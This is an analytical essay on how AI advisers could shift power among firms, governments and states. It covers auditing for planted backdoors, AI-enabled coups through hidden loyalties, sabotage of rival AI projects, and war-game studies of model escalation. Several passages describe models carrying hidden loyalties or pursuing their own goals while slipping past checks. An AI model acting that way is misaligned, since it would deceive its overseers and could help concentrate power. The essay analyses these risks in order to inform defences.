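The oldest way to judge an adviser whose reasoning is too difficult to follow is to look at its record. This works well for forecasts and decisions with quick results, but badly against deliberate deception, because a hidden loyalty may not affect the advice until the one question that matters. Random checks have the same weakness. If the minister's plan has 2,000 steps and 20 contain ordinary mistakes, staff who check 100 steps at random have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, but a 5 per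 cent chance of finding a single harmful step that someone has planted.

Independent auditors can also look for planted faults by tracing where the training data came from, testing the model for hidden triggers and searching its parameters for suspicious patterns. Banerjee and Aarne recommend all three, as well as protecting the computers that developers use for training and monitoring the model at work in case the other defences have failed. They want American intelligence agencies to test developers' security by attacking it, and private security firms to try to poison frontier models. They consider all these defences seriously underdeveloped, so at present a clean audit should reassure a government only a little.

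Rival advisers may be more useful in the short run. The minister could ask two systems from different developers to plan the same emergency. If they disagree on only 60 of the 2,000 steps, her staff have time to study all 60. At each of those steps, either at least one system is wrong or the choice is a matter of values, so her staff know where to look without having to decide which system is cleverer. But this only works if the systems make different mistakes. If each misses a given kind of flaw 10 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both miss it only 1 per cent of the time. If one developer trained its model on the other's answers, both could miss it close to 10 per cent of the time.

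Another approach is to build tools that question the user. Koon (2025) calls them "preconclusive" in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, because they supply relevant information and ways of thinking about it but leave the conclusion to the person. Such a tool might ask the minister which hospitals could share a generator, or how her plan would look to someone in a remote village. Koon, a physician, proposes this without testing it. The results for people who asked for hints offer some support, and Liu and colleagues mention that a version of the maths assistant designed as a tutor partly protected the pupils' skills. But questions can also steer people. A tool that always asked about cost and never about fairness would influence the plan without recommending anything. The user also gives up some of the AI's judgement, which accounts for most of the measured improvement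 in forecasting.

These methods all become harder to use as the holder's lead grows. A secret model has no public record, and every outside auditor is another person who might leak it. If the model is far better than every other system, none of them will be good enough to find its subtler mistakes. A government with several comparable models can check each against the others, which puts it in a better position to direct them. But its rivals can probably get similar models, so it has less advantage to gain.

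## Companies, governments and the public

A firm that rents the best AI model on the market has to assume that its competitors rent it too. The management scholar Jay Barney argued in 1991, in what is now a standard view among business strategy researchers, that a resource gives a firm a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare, hard to copy and hard to replace. Electricity is valuable to a bakery, for example, but gives it no advantage over other bakeries that also have it. To get a lasting edge from AI, a firm needs either exclusive access to a better system or something of its own to add, such as private data or staff who know which of the AI's suggestions to ignore.

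Firms still gain from an input that everyone can buy, but competition tends to pass the gains on to customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes seven randomised experiments at a large online retailer between September 2023 and June 2024. The effects on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3 per cent. The largest came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, when they had previously had no live help. Better search and better product descriptions raised sales by 2 to 3 per cent. But these experiments compared shoppers on the same site. If every retailer adds a chatbot, shoppers have less reason to prefer this one, and Fang and colleagues say that adoption across the industry might offset the gains.

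Company accounts are at least consistent with this. In a 2026 working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues, summarised by the think tank ITIF, a one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of a firm's share of AI workers went with 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker from 2018 to 2024. But companies that showed more signs of adopting AI did not have better operating margins, according to Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different*. If both are right, AI may be making firms more productive without letting them keep much of the benefit. Neither analysis was an experiment, and a well-run firm might hire AI specialists and grow quickly without one causing the other.

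### Who gains most

In customer support, AI mostly helps weaker workers catch up. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 support agents. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34 per cent, while the most experienced hardly improved, probably because the assistant passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

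An AI assistant can even make the best workers perform worse. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of Alibaba's customer-service agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The agents with the lowest ratings gained the most. The top fifth received lower ratings from customers, who also came back more often with the same problem. These agents trusted and used the assistant less than their colleagues did, so they probably weren't copying bad advice. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they stayed away from each conversation for longer. A company whose main advantage was its excellent staff would therefore have gained little from this tool, while a competitor with mediocre staff would have caught up.

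Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the performance gap between more and less educated people. In late 2025 they gave 1,174 Argentine adults an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information, and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows each group's average score, in standard deviations above the average for the less educated group without AI.

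| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people. Less educated people with the assistant also performed about 0.7 standard deviations better than more educated people without it. That difference was larger than the original education gap, so the tool mattered more than education on this task. This is fairly reassuring if everyone can get the tool, but much less so if only one side can.

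When the researchers took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions, the less educated group still did slightly better than if they had never had it, by 0.17 standard deviations, but they were again 0.20 standard deviations behind the more educated group. People who had used the assistant heavily did well on the main task regardless of their own effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard.

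*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs who ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 business adviser questions over WhatsApp, and the other half received standard training guides. Over about two and a half months, the adviser had no statistically significant average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 per cent better.

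The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the stronger ones picked suggestions that suited their circumstances. This may explain why the experiments disagree. A support agent or a test participant can often use the AI's text with little change, so the AI supplies the skill they lack. But a restaurant owner who gets ten plausible ideas has to judge which of them would badly harm her business. The gap may not last, because a newer model might give better advice than GPT-4 did, or ask more questions before giving any.

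Knowing where to use AI can also be valuable. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 high-growth start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for it than the rest, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. The gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical start-up probably gained much less than the average suggests. No start-up was given exclusive access to anything, so the experiment is good evidence that a firm can gain an edge by knowing how to use a tool that others also have. That edge may be hard to keep, because competitors can also find out what other firms are doing.

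AI also seems to make it easier to enter a market. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more firms started after ChatGPT appeared, with small and first-time entrepreneurs accounting for the entire increase. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI did as well at developing new product ideas as two-person teams without it. However, *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that high-quality ventures have not increased in proportion to the number of new ones. An established firm may therefore face many more small competitors but few additional serious ones.

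All this evidence concerns tools that anyone could have rented. It suggests that AI changes which firms do well without making any of them impossible to compete with. It is of very little use for predicting what would happen if one firm had a much better system and refused to share it.

### Developers as a special case

AI developers own their models, so they can use them early, choose who else gets them, and modify them. A bank that rents a model to help predict interest rates can write better instructions for it, but the developer can train a special version, run a million copies overnight and switch off the refusals that the bank would encounter.

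In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the AI researcher Lukas Finnveden expects the leading AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in building epistemic tools, because they have access to the best models and algorithms. He wants these companies and governments to start investing in the tools as soon as possible, because they will make some of the most important decisions and he wants those decisions to be well informed. He adds that if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that each can check how the others use them.

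An AI developer's advantage in other industries has limits. A developer competing with a bank, for example, would lack the bank's customers and records. If it used its best model to compete with its own customers, they would also have a strong reason to switch to another supplier. Selling the model is usually the easier way to make money from it. These limits depend on competition, though, because customers would have no good alternative if no other supplier's model were nearly as good.

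Forethought also worries that the organisation with the best epistemic tools could use what it learns from them to gain money or political influence, and then use those gains to stay ahead. This loop could become stronger as AI does more of the development work. At present, a small team with good ideas can build a useful forecasting tool. If AI systems can do the designing, programming and testing, the best tools may belong to whoever can pay for the most computing power.

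A relative lead grows this way only if doubling the budget more than doubles the return. Suppose one trading firm spends R times as much on its tools as another, the tools earn it R^b times as much, and both firms spend all their earnings on the next round of tools. If b is 1, the ratio of their budgets never changes. If the richer firm starts with twice the budget, the ratio after ten rounds falls to about 1.08 when b is 0.8 and rises to about 73 when b is 1.2.

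Forecasting doesn't seem to reward ever-larger investments at the moment. Cheap AI forecasts already roughly match the best people's, and it isn't clear that spending a thousand times as much would improve them greatly. A bigger budget buys answers to many more questions, but the extra answers are probably less valuable, since a sensible firm asks the important questions first. A trading firm would also run into the limit that kept the Medallion fund small. Forethought's own 2026 *Design sketches* of tools for strategic awareness says only that the rich could get richer if the tools keep rewarding larger investments.

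Political influence seems more dangerous than money, because a political winner can change the rules. A trading firm with better forecasts can't stop its competitors from buying forecasts too, but a governing party could use state-funded tools, classify the results, and make it harder for the opposition to get similar tools. It wouldn't need b to be above 1, since it could shrink the opposition's budget directly.

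### Who decides how a model is used

In early 2026, the American AI company Anthropic fought publicly with its own government over military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar safeguards. Anthropic sued, and the first court rulings were mixed.

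Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, and the government could punish it for refusing, but neither could make the other accept its terms. Both could walk away because the market had other suppliers and other customers. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or take control of the company. If the government had been the only customer that mattered, Anthropic could hardly have held out. A company's ability to withhold its model therefore seems to depend a good deal on how replaceable the company is, so the more exclusive a capability becomes, the more likely a government is to use force to get it.

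The dispute also shows the risk of relying on suppliers' terms to protect the public. A government can avoid a restriction in one company's contract by switching to another capable supplier, unless all of them insist on a similar restriction or the law imposes one.

### Seizing a state

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could gain enormous power through AI without being ahead of every rival in the world. The group would only have to overpower its opponents at home, and would then command whatever the state already had.

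The argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required a lot of people. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep paying pensions, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all go along with it is about 12 per cent. AI has no fear or family ties that might make it refuse, so if it can do the work of 15 of them, that chance rises to 59 per cent.

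Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. Leaders might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone might plant a hidden loyalty in systems that the government later relies on. Or a few people, such as the head of an AI company or a head of state, might have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. For most of these, the group wouldn't need much public support or money, as long as it controlled enough computing power.

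One objection is that armies still consist mostly of people, and replacing them with machines would take years of visible purchases that a parliament could stop. Until then, a group with brilliant plans but no troops would have little power. This objection is convincing for now, but it weakens with every job that governments hand over to AI, which is the first of the three routes.

The group would also need a large lead, at least if it relied on exclusive access. If the courts, the opposition and other companies have AI that is nearly as good, they can use it to look for the plot and plan against it. Hadshar seems to accept a version of this. In a forum discussion of whether AI would bring huge economies of scale, she wrote (as rosehadshar) that these would lead to extreme concentration only in combination with a big gap in capabilities. If many people have similarly powerful systems, she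 sees no reason why any one country should dominate. The leading companies have recently overtaken one another every few months, so a group relying on such a lead would have little time to take over a country.

Plotters, like the minister, would be relying on an AI they couldn't check, and they couldn't ask many people to watch it. This would give an AI with goals of its own an excellent opportunity to pursue them. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

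The AI might also refuse. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends that military systems follow principles against attacking civilians and require authorisation from several independent people before taking extreme actions. This could work well against a rogue general, but it would work less well against whoever trains the model, because they could train the refusals out unless someone else could inspect the result.

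The argument remains a forecast, since nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the probabilities in the example above are invented. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives reasons for hope, which include that preventing such concentration is in most people's interests and that measures such as audits and better security look quite practical. But people have to notice what is happening to act on their interests, and fast progress and competition could make that harder. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that this gradual loss of understanding, along with growing economic inequality, could be just as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

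Faster technological change favours those who can act without waiting for institutions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. But technology wouldn't speed up everything equally. A court that needs six months to hear a case would still need six months, while technology advanced as much as it now does in five years. A president with an excellent AI adviser could act many times before the court's first ruling.

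### Spreading the tools

One remedy is to give everybody good epistemic tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the best AI. They also want people to start building tools for collective decisions before progress becomes too fast. Forethought has sketched what the tools might look like.

One proposed forecasting tool would be as easy to use as a search engine. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information and return probabilities with an explanation. A scenario-planning tool would work more like a role-playing game. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, AI systems would play the main actors, and another AI would decide what happens next. The tool would run the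 game hundreds of times to find where small changes make a large difference. A third tool would analyse public information such as financial disclosures, so that anyone reading about a politician's decision could see who stood to gain from it.

Some of these are much easier to check than others. People can compare past forecasts with what happened. The scenario tool depends heavily on the AI that acts as referee, and nobody can confirm a scenario set in 2030 until then. The analysis of public information might produce several plausible motives for a decision, with no way to tell which was real.

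Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) adds tools for coordination. One would interview the members of a group, find out where they agree and suggest decisions they could all accept. Another would negotiate on people's behalf through a neutral system with access to each side's confidential information. A third would let an organisation prove that it was keeping a promise without revealing all its records.

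In *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, Hadshar argues that such tools would protect democracy. Leaders who dismantle a democracy often have the support of voters or legislators, which is harder to get if those people understand their own interests. Courts and parliaments also pay attention to public opinion, so a better-informed public would make them more willing to resist. It might be enough for only some people to use the tools, such as journalists analysing public records or a few important officials seeking advice. People can also build the tools without waiting for a new law.

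She also cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups are essentially coordination problems. Most officers want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. This is why plotters used to seize the radio station first and announce that they had already won. If every officer could check within minutes which units had moved, the bluff would be more likely to fail. By the same logic, accurate information would help a plot that most of the army supported.

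Hadshar says she is giving only one side of the argument, and she mentions some gaps in it. A leader could be so powerful that public opposition made no difference, or could make a deal with powerful companies against the public interest. Another problem is that the tools might at first mainly improve the understanding of people who already have power. Forethought expects the main initial users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools take time to use well and may need a lot of computing power. The public would benefit mostly indirectly, for example through better journalism.

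Oliver Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation warns that tools for coordination also help cartels and hostile actors. A standard model of price-fixing shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the members of a cartel share its profits equally, and a member that secretly undercuts the others takes all the profits until they notice, after which the cartel collapses and nobody makes anything. If money next month is worth 1 per cent less than money now, cheating doesn't pay as long as

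0.99^m ≥ 1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of firms and m is the number of months it takes to notice. When it takes a year, the cartel can hold together with at most eight firms. When an AI auditor notices within a month, it can hold together with 100. Real cartels have other problems, such as prosecutors, but a tool that lets people trust one another's promises works for bad promises too. The same auditor could help 100 companies keep an agreement not to release dangerous models.

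Some tools probably help defenders more than attackers. A tool that traces where a claim came from, for example, helps honest people and makes lying harder. Checking a proposal is also often easier than inventing one. Working out whether a bill would let the president dismiss judges takes less skill than designing a bill that does it unnoticed. This favours defenders as long as they can see the proposal and know what to look for, so a clever attacker would spread the new powers across several dull bills or do the important part in secret.

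Other tools could favour either people who abuse power or people who try to check them. An AI that finds loopholes in a constitution would help people close them, but closing one may take a two-thirds majority, while a determined president could exploit it alone. A journalist and a secret police force could both use a tool that connects scattered public records, but the police would also have private records to add. Scenario planning would let plotters rehearse a coup hundreds of times in private, though it would also let their opponents rehearse the defence.

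The advantage can also change as AI improves. Forethought points out that building a good tool for tracking misinformation currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. If AI supplies the judgement, the main requirement becomes computing power, which irresponsible organisations can buy as easily as anyone else. Forethought's best guess is that tools for strategic awareness will do more good than harm, especially if many people have them, but it calls this a judgement worth revisiting, which seems about right given how little anyone has measured.

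Holding the tools back wouldn't avoid the problem, because the developers would still have them, and so would the governments and companies they chose to supply. But 80,000 Hours is right that distributing powerful AI widely also has risks, and developers already restrict the release of advanced hacking abilities for that reason. The case for spreading a tool weakens as the harm a single hostile user could do with it grows. It is strongest for tools such as those that trace claims to their source, where misuse does limited damage and the public benefits from everyone knowing the same things.

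For tools in between, it might be enough to give them to institutions whose job is to check one another. Finnveden suggests a non-partisan government agency that uses AI to inform decisions, or reviews whether other parts of government are using it honestly. He also wants groups with different politics to verify the AI for themselves, or train their own and see whether the answers agree. Most political parties can't afford to train a frontier model, but testing one is much cheaper, and Forethought suggests that organisations with little money and good incentives could publish independent evaluations. This would work best with more than one supplier, because an opposition party that gets its advice from the same model as the government will tend to miss the same things, and the developer could cut off the party's access.

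## Competition between states

A company that falls behind in AI can change suppliers or go to court, but a state can also spy on the leading state, break into its data centres or go to war. Governments therefore need some idea of how large an AI advantage between states could become. Their advisers disagree widely about this, in part over where the advantage would come from. AI might amplify the reasoning of a state's leaders and help them judge better. It might instead invent a weapon that no rival could resist, and the state could then win even if its leaders reasoned no better than before.

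### Would a few months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of months could be decisive. He expected companies to automate AI research soon after AI could match their researchers, and thought this could produce a decade of progress in a year or less. A country that automated AI research first could then use the same AI systems to develop weapons.

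Aschenbrenner's historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost about 300 people and Iraq lost many thousands. The coalition had better sensors, guided bombs and some stealth aircraft, but Iraqi engineers would have understood all of this technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence could bring an equally lopsided advantage and could overcome even nuclear weapons, for example by finding submarines or sending swarms of tiny drones to disable missiles.

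The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition won the Gulf War so easily because it had better weapons and because its opponents made serious mistakes, such as digging their tanks in badly and failing to post proper lookouts. He thought the coalition would have suffered much heavier losses with only one of these advantages. If he is right, a technological lead helps most against an enemy who fights incompetently, and a rival with good AI advice might avoid the worst mistakes even if its weapons were older.

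Hardly any of the advantage Aschenbrenner describes depends on people reasoning better. AI systems do the research and leaders need only decide to use the results, so his argument could hold even if AI never improved the decisions of generals or diplomats.

### Sabotage

States might act against a rival's AI project before knowing whether it would give a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, argue that states will sabotage any rival that comes close to dominance. Other states would want to stop the project because the rival could dictate terms to them if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of its AI.

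Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already roughly describes where the leading states stand. A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that sabotage is less likely to lead to a general war.

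For the threat of sabotage to deter anyone, states must be able to notice a dangerous project in time and do lasting damage to it. Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, suggests that the damage may not last. The computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later ran many more. Suppose an AI project needs 12 months of undisturbed work, and a saboteur sets it back three months every six months. The project would then take 18 months. The six-month delay would help a rival that was catching up, but it would only postpone defeat for a rival that was making no progress.

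Sabotage also works better against some kinds of advantage than others. Large-scale automated AI research needs data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. A cabinet that gets better advice from AI needs far less computing power, and its rivals would see no outward sign that its decisions had improved. There is also no obvious point at which rivals would find this improvement intolerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are mainly worried about automated research and the weapons that might follow from it, so this limits the scope of their argument but doesn't refute it. A rival that wanted to damage a government's judgement would probably do better to corrupt its AI adviser than to destroy it.

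### Planning for several futures

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, think governments should not plan around any single scenario. Their 2025 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, says that AI as capable as people might produce a sudden "wonder weapon" or gradually shift the balance of power between states. It might also help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, or become an independent actor that nobody controls. The fifth problem is instability as states race to build such AI or react to one another's progress.

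Mitre and Predd warn that a policy aimed at one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that expects a wonder weapon will want to hurry and work in secret, which would alarm its rivals and leave less time to make sure the AI obeys. Of these problems, only the gradual shift in power could come largely from better human decisions, such as wiser spending on defence or quicker planning. It could equally come from automation that made one economy much larger, in which case amplified reasoning would contribute little.

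This position is easy to agree with because it rules out so little, but it becomes more useful when a government has to choose between two actual policies. An agreement to warn other states about accidents would help with at least two of the problems and have few drawbacks if the others never arose, whereas a crash programme would help mainly in a future where the wonder weapon exists.

### Missiles, allies and slow armies

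Many strategists doubt that AI will let any state dominate the others, and they usually cite nuclear weapons first. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that even a state with very capable AI would struggle to remove a major power's ability to retaliate. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers at the same moment, destroy them and intercept any surviving missiles, while the defender hid, moved and added decoys.

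The attack must also work almost perfectly. Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37 per cent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 90 per cent, which still leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives and could destroy a city. The outcomes might not be independent, though. A single method that revealed every submarine could make complete success much more likely, but the attacker couldn't rehearse the attack.

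Nuclear weapons protect a state mainly from conquest. They did not stop the Soviet Union from falling behind economically and then breaking up. A state with much better AI might likewise get what it wanted from a nuclear-armed rival through trade, spying or political pressure. But by Bostrom's definition, a rival that can still destroy the leading state's cities is not completely dominated.

Alliances are a weaker obstacle, although the leading country depends on others more than its lead suggests. American companies design the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build. If the United States used its AI to threaten its allies, they could stop supplying it. Losing those supplies would do less harm if the United States already had enough chips, or if its AI had made the suppliers unnecessary.

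Slow adoption may be the most important obstacle to a decisive advantage outside a nuclear crisis. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that inventing a general-purpose technology first matters less to a country's rise than spreading it through the whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Armies can also be slow to adopt technology. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with tanks that were no more numerous and often worse armed than those it faced. The Germans grouped their tanks together, put radios in them and coordinated them with aircraft.

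That example is evidence for the importance of reasoning as much as for the slowness of adoption, because both sides had tanks but one had better ideas about how to use them. Adoption can also be quick when the need is desperate. Ukraine had almost no industry making small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, and by 2024 it was making more than a million drones a year. Better advice requires even less equipment than drones, but it does require commanders who will act on it, and peacetime armies have a poor record of promoting such people.

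### AI in military and diplomatic judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means working out how much each possible result matters. AI makes prediction easier, so people use more of it, and the parts of a decision that go with it, such as judgement, become more valuable.

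In 1988 the crew of an American warship wrongly decided to fire on an approaching aircraft and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. A captain facing the same decision now might have a system that tells him the aircraft is hostile with a probability of 85 per cent. If he thinks shooting down an airliner would be nine times as bad as failing to shoot at an attacker, he should fire only when the probability is above 90 per cent. If he thinks it would be four times as bad, the threshold is 80 per cent and he should fire on the same prediction. A navy that can make predictions easily will face far more choices like this, and someone must decide beforehand how bad each kind of error would be relative to the other.

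Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where data are good and everyone agrees on the aim, as in much of logistics, but strategy usually has neither condition. They also expect enemies to adapt by corrupting each other's data and confusing each other's aims, so wars fought with AI may be slow and uncertain rather than quick and decisive. This is a fairly strong argument that better prediction alone would not give a state a decisive advantage.

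The argument is dated in one respect. In 2022, military AI mostly meant programs that classified images or estimated probabilities. Now the captain can also ask a model how to weigh an airliner against a warship, and get an answer with reasons. He might accept it, so judgement can become more valuable even as people exercise less of it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

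Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 people in nine countries used advice from an AI or a human analyst when identifying aircraft in pictures. People who knew almost nothing about AI were somewhat reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. An army that gives every officer a short introduction to AI might therefore increase over-reliance.

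The US Army War College has tried an AI adviser in a classroom. Such a trial can show whether officers find the advice useful and whether they argue with it, but not whether their strategy would have won, for the same reasons that strategy is hard to measure elsewhere.

In 2025 a team led by Benjamin Jensen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, gave seven AI models 400 hypothetical scenarios about matters such as escalation, intervention and alliances, and asked them to choose a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were relatively cautious, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba were more likely to recommend escalation. Several models also recommended more forceful action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia. A foreign ministry that chose a model based on price might therefore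 adopt a more aggressive policy without realizing that the model had influenced it.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. The possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when a known deadline was near.

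These results are alarming, but they are weaker evidence about real crises than they seem. The models may have treated the exercise as a text game in which nobody dies. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people often use nuclear weapons in war games too. Escalation also depends on the setup. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which models had tended to escalate, and substantially reduced the escalation with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make.

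In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared more than 200 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models made broadly similar choices but differed on particular actions. When the researchers told the models to play strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices hardly changed. That is a serious fault in a system a government might use to predict a foreign leader's behavior.

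In all these crises the AI either decides alone or plays alongside a human team that has no AI. None of them measures uplift or synergy for leaders with an AI adviser, and nobody seems to have measured either well. So far there is much less evidence that AI-assisted statesmen could outmanoeuvre everyone else than that AI can speed up weapons design.

### Acting on a false belief

Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could cause a war even if no state can gain one. Suppose a state weighs losses by their probability and sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's AI project will lead to a loss of 100. It will accept an expected loss of up to 20 to prevent this. Sabotaging the project would remove the danger, but would use resources worth 2 and carry a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, with a loss of 100. The expected loss from sabotage is 12, so the state goes ahead. If the true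 probability of the danger was only 1 per cent, the state has accepted a 10 per cent chance of war to avoid an expected loss of 1.

If a state wrongly believes that a rival's AI project would give the rival a decisive advantage, the rival can't easily correct the mistake. A state with a dangerous project would also promise that it was harmless, and extra guards around a data centre look the same whether they protect a weapon or a trade secret. Mitre and Predd similarly argue that what states believe about the advantage of being first could matter as much as the technology.

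The belief that AI would give its holder a decisive advantage already has powerful supporters. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. He may have meant only that the country leading in AI will be richer, but an official in Beijing has to consider that he meant it will have a decisive advantage.

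States have acted on mistaken fears before. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. This better information ended the fear, but the build-up it had encouraged continued, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, mainly on the stated ground that it had weapons of mass destruction, but found no stockpiles.

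### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, and its precautions slow it down by that amount. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

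A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With e at 1, a team minds its rival's success as much as a disaster. When only two teams are racing, the winner's level of safety (never more than 1) depends on what they know:

- If neither knows any capability, even its own, s = μ/(2e).
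- If each knows only its own capability, c, then s = c/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's lead.

The last formula is the easiest to understand when e is 1. The team that is behind would then drop every precaution for a chance of winning, so the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead will cover. In a close race that is almost none. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when e is 1:

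| μ | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing more about a rival's progress can raise the danger, nearly tripling it when μ is 4. For example, publishing a ranking of secret AI projects might lead the second-placed team to decide it could win by skipping some tests.

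This doesn't always happen. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is about 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both know everything. This comparison is the relevant one for states because they know something about their own projects. Whether the extra information raises or lowers the risk depends on how much states fear each other and how much precautions slow them down.

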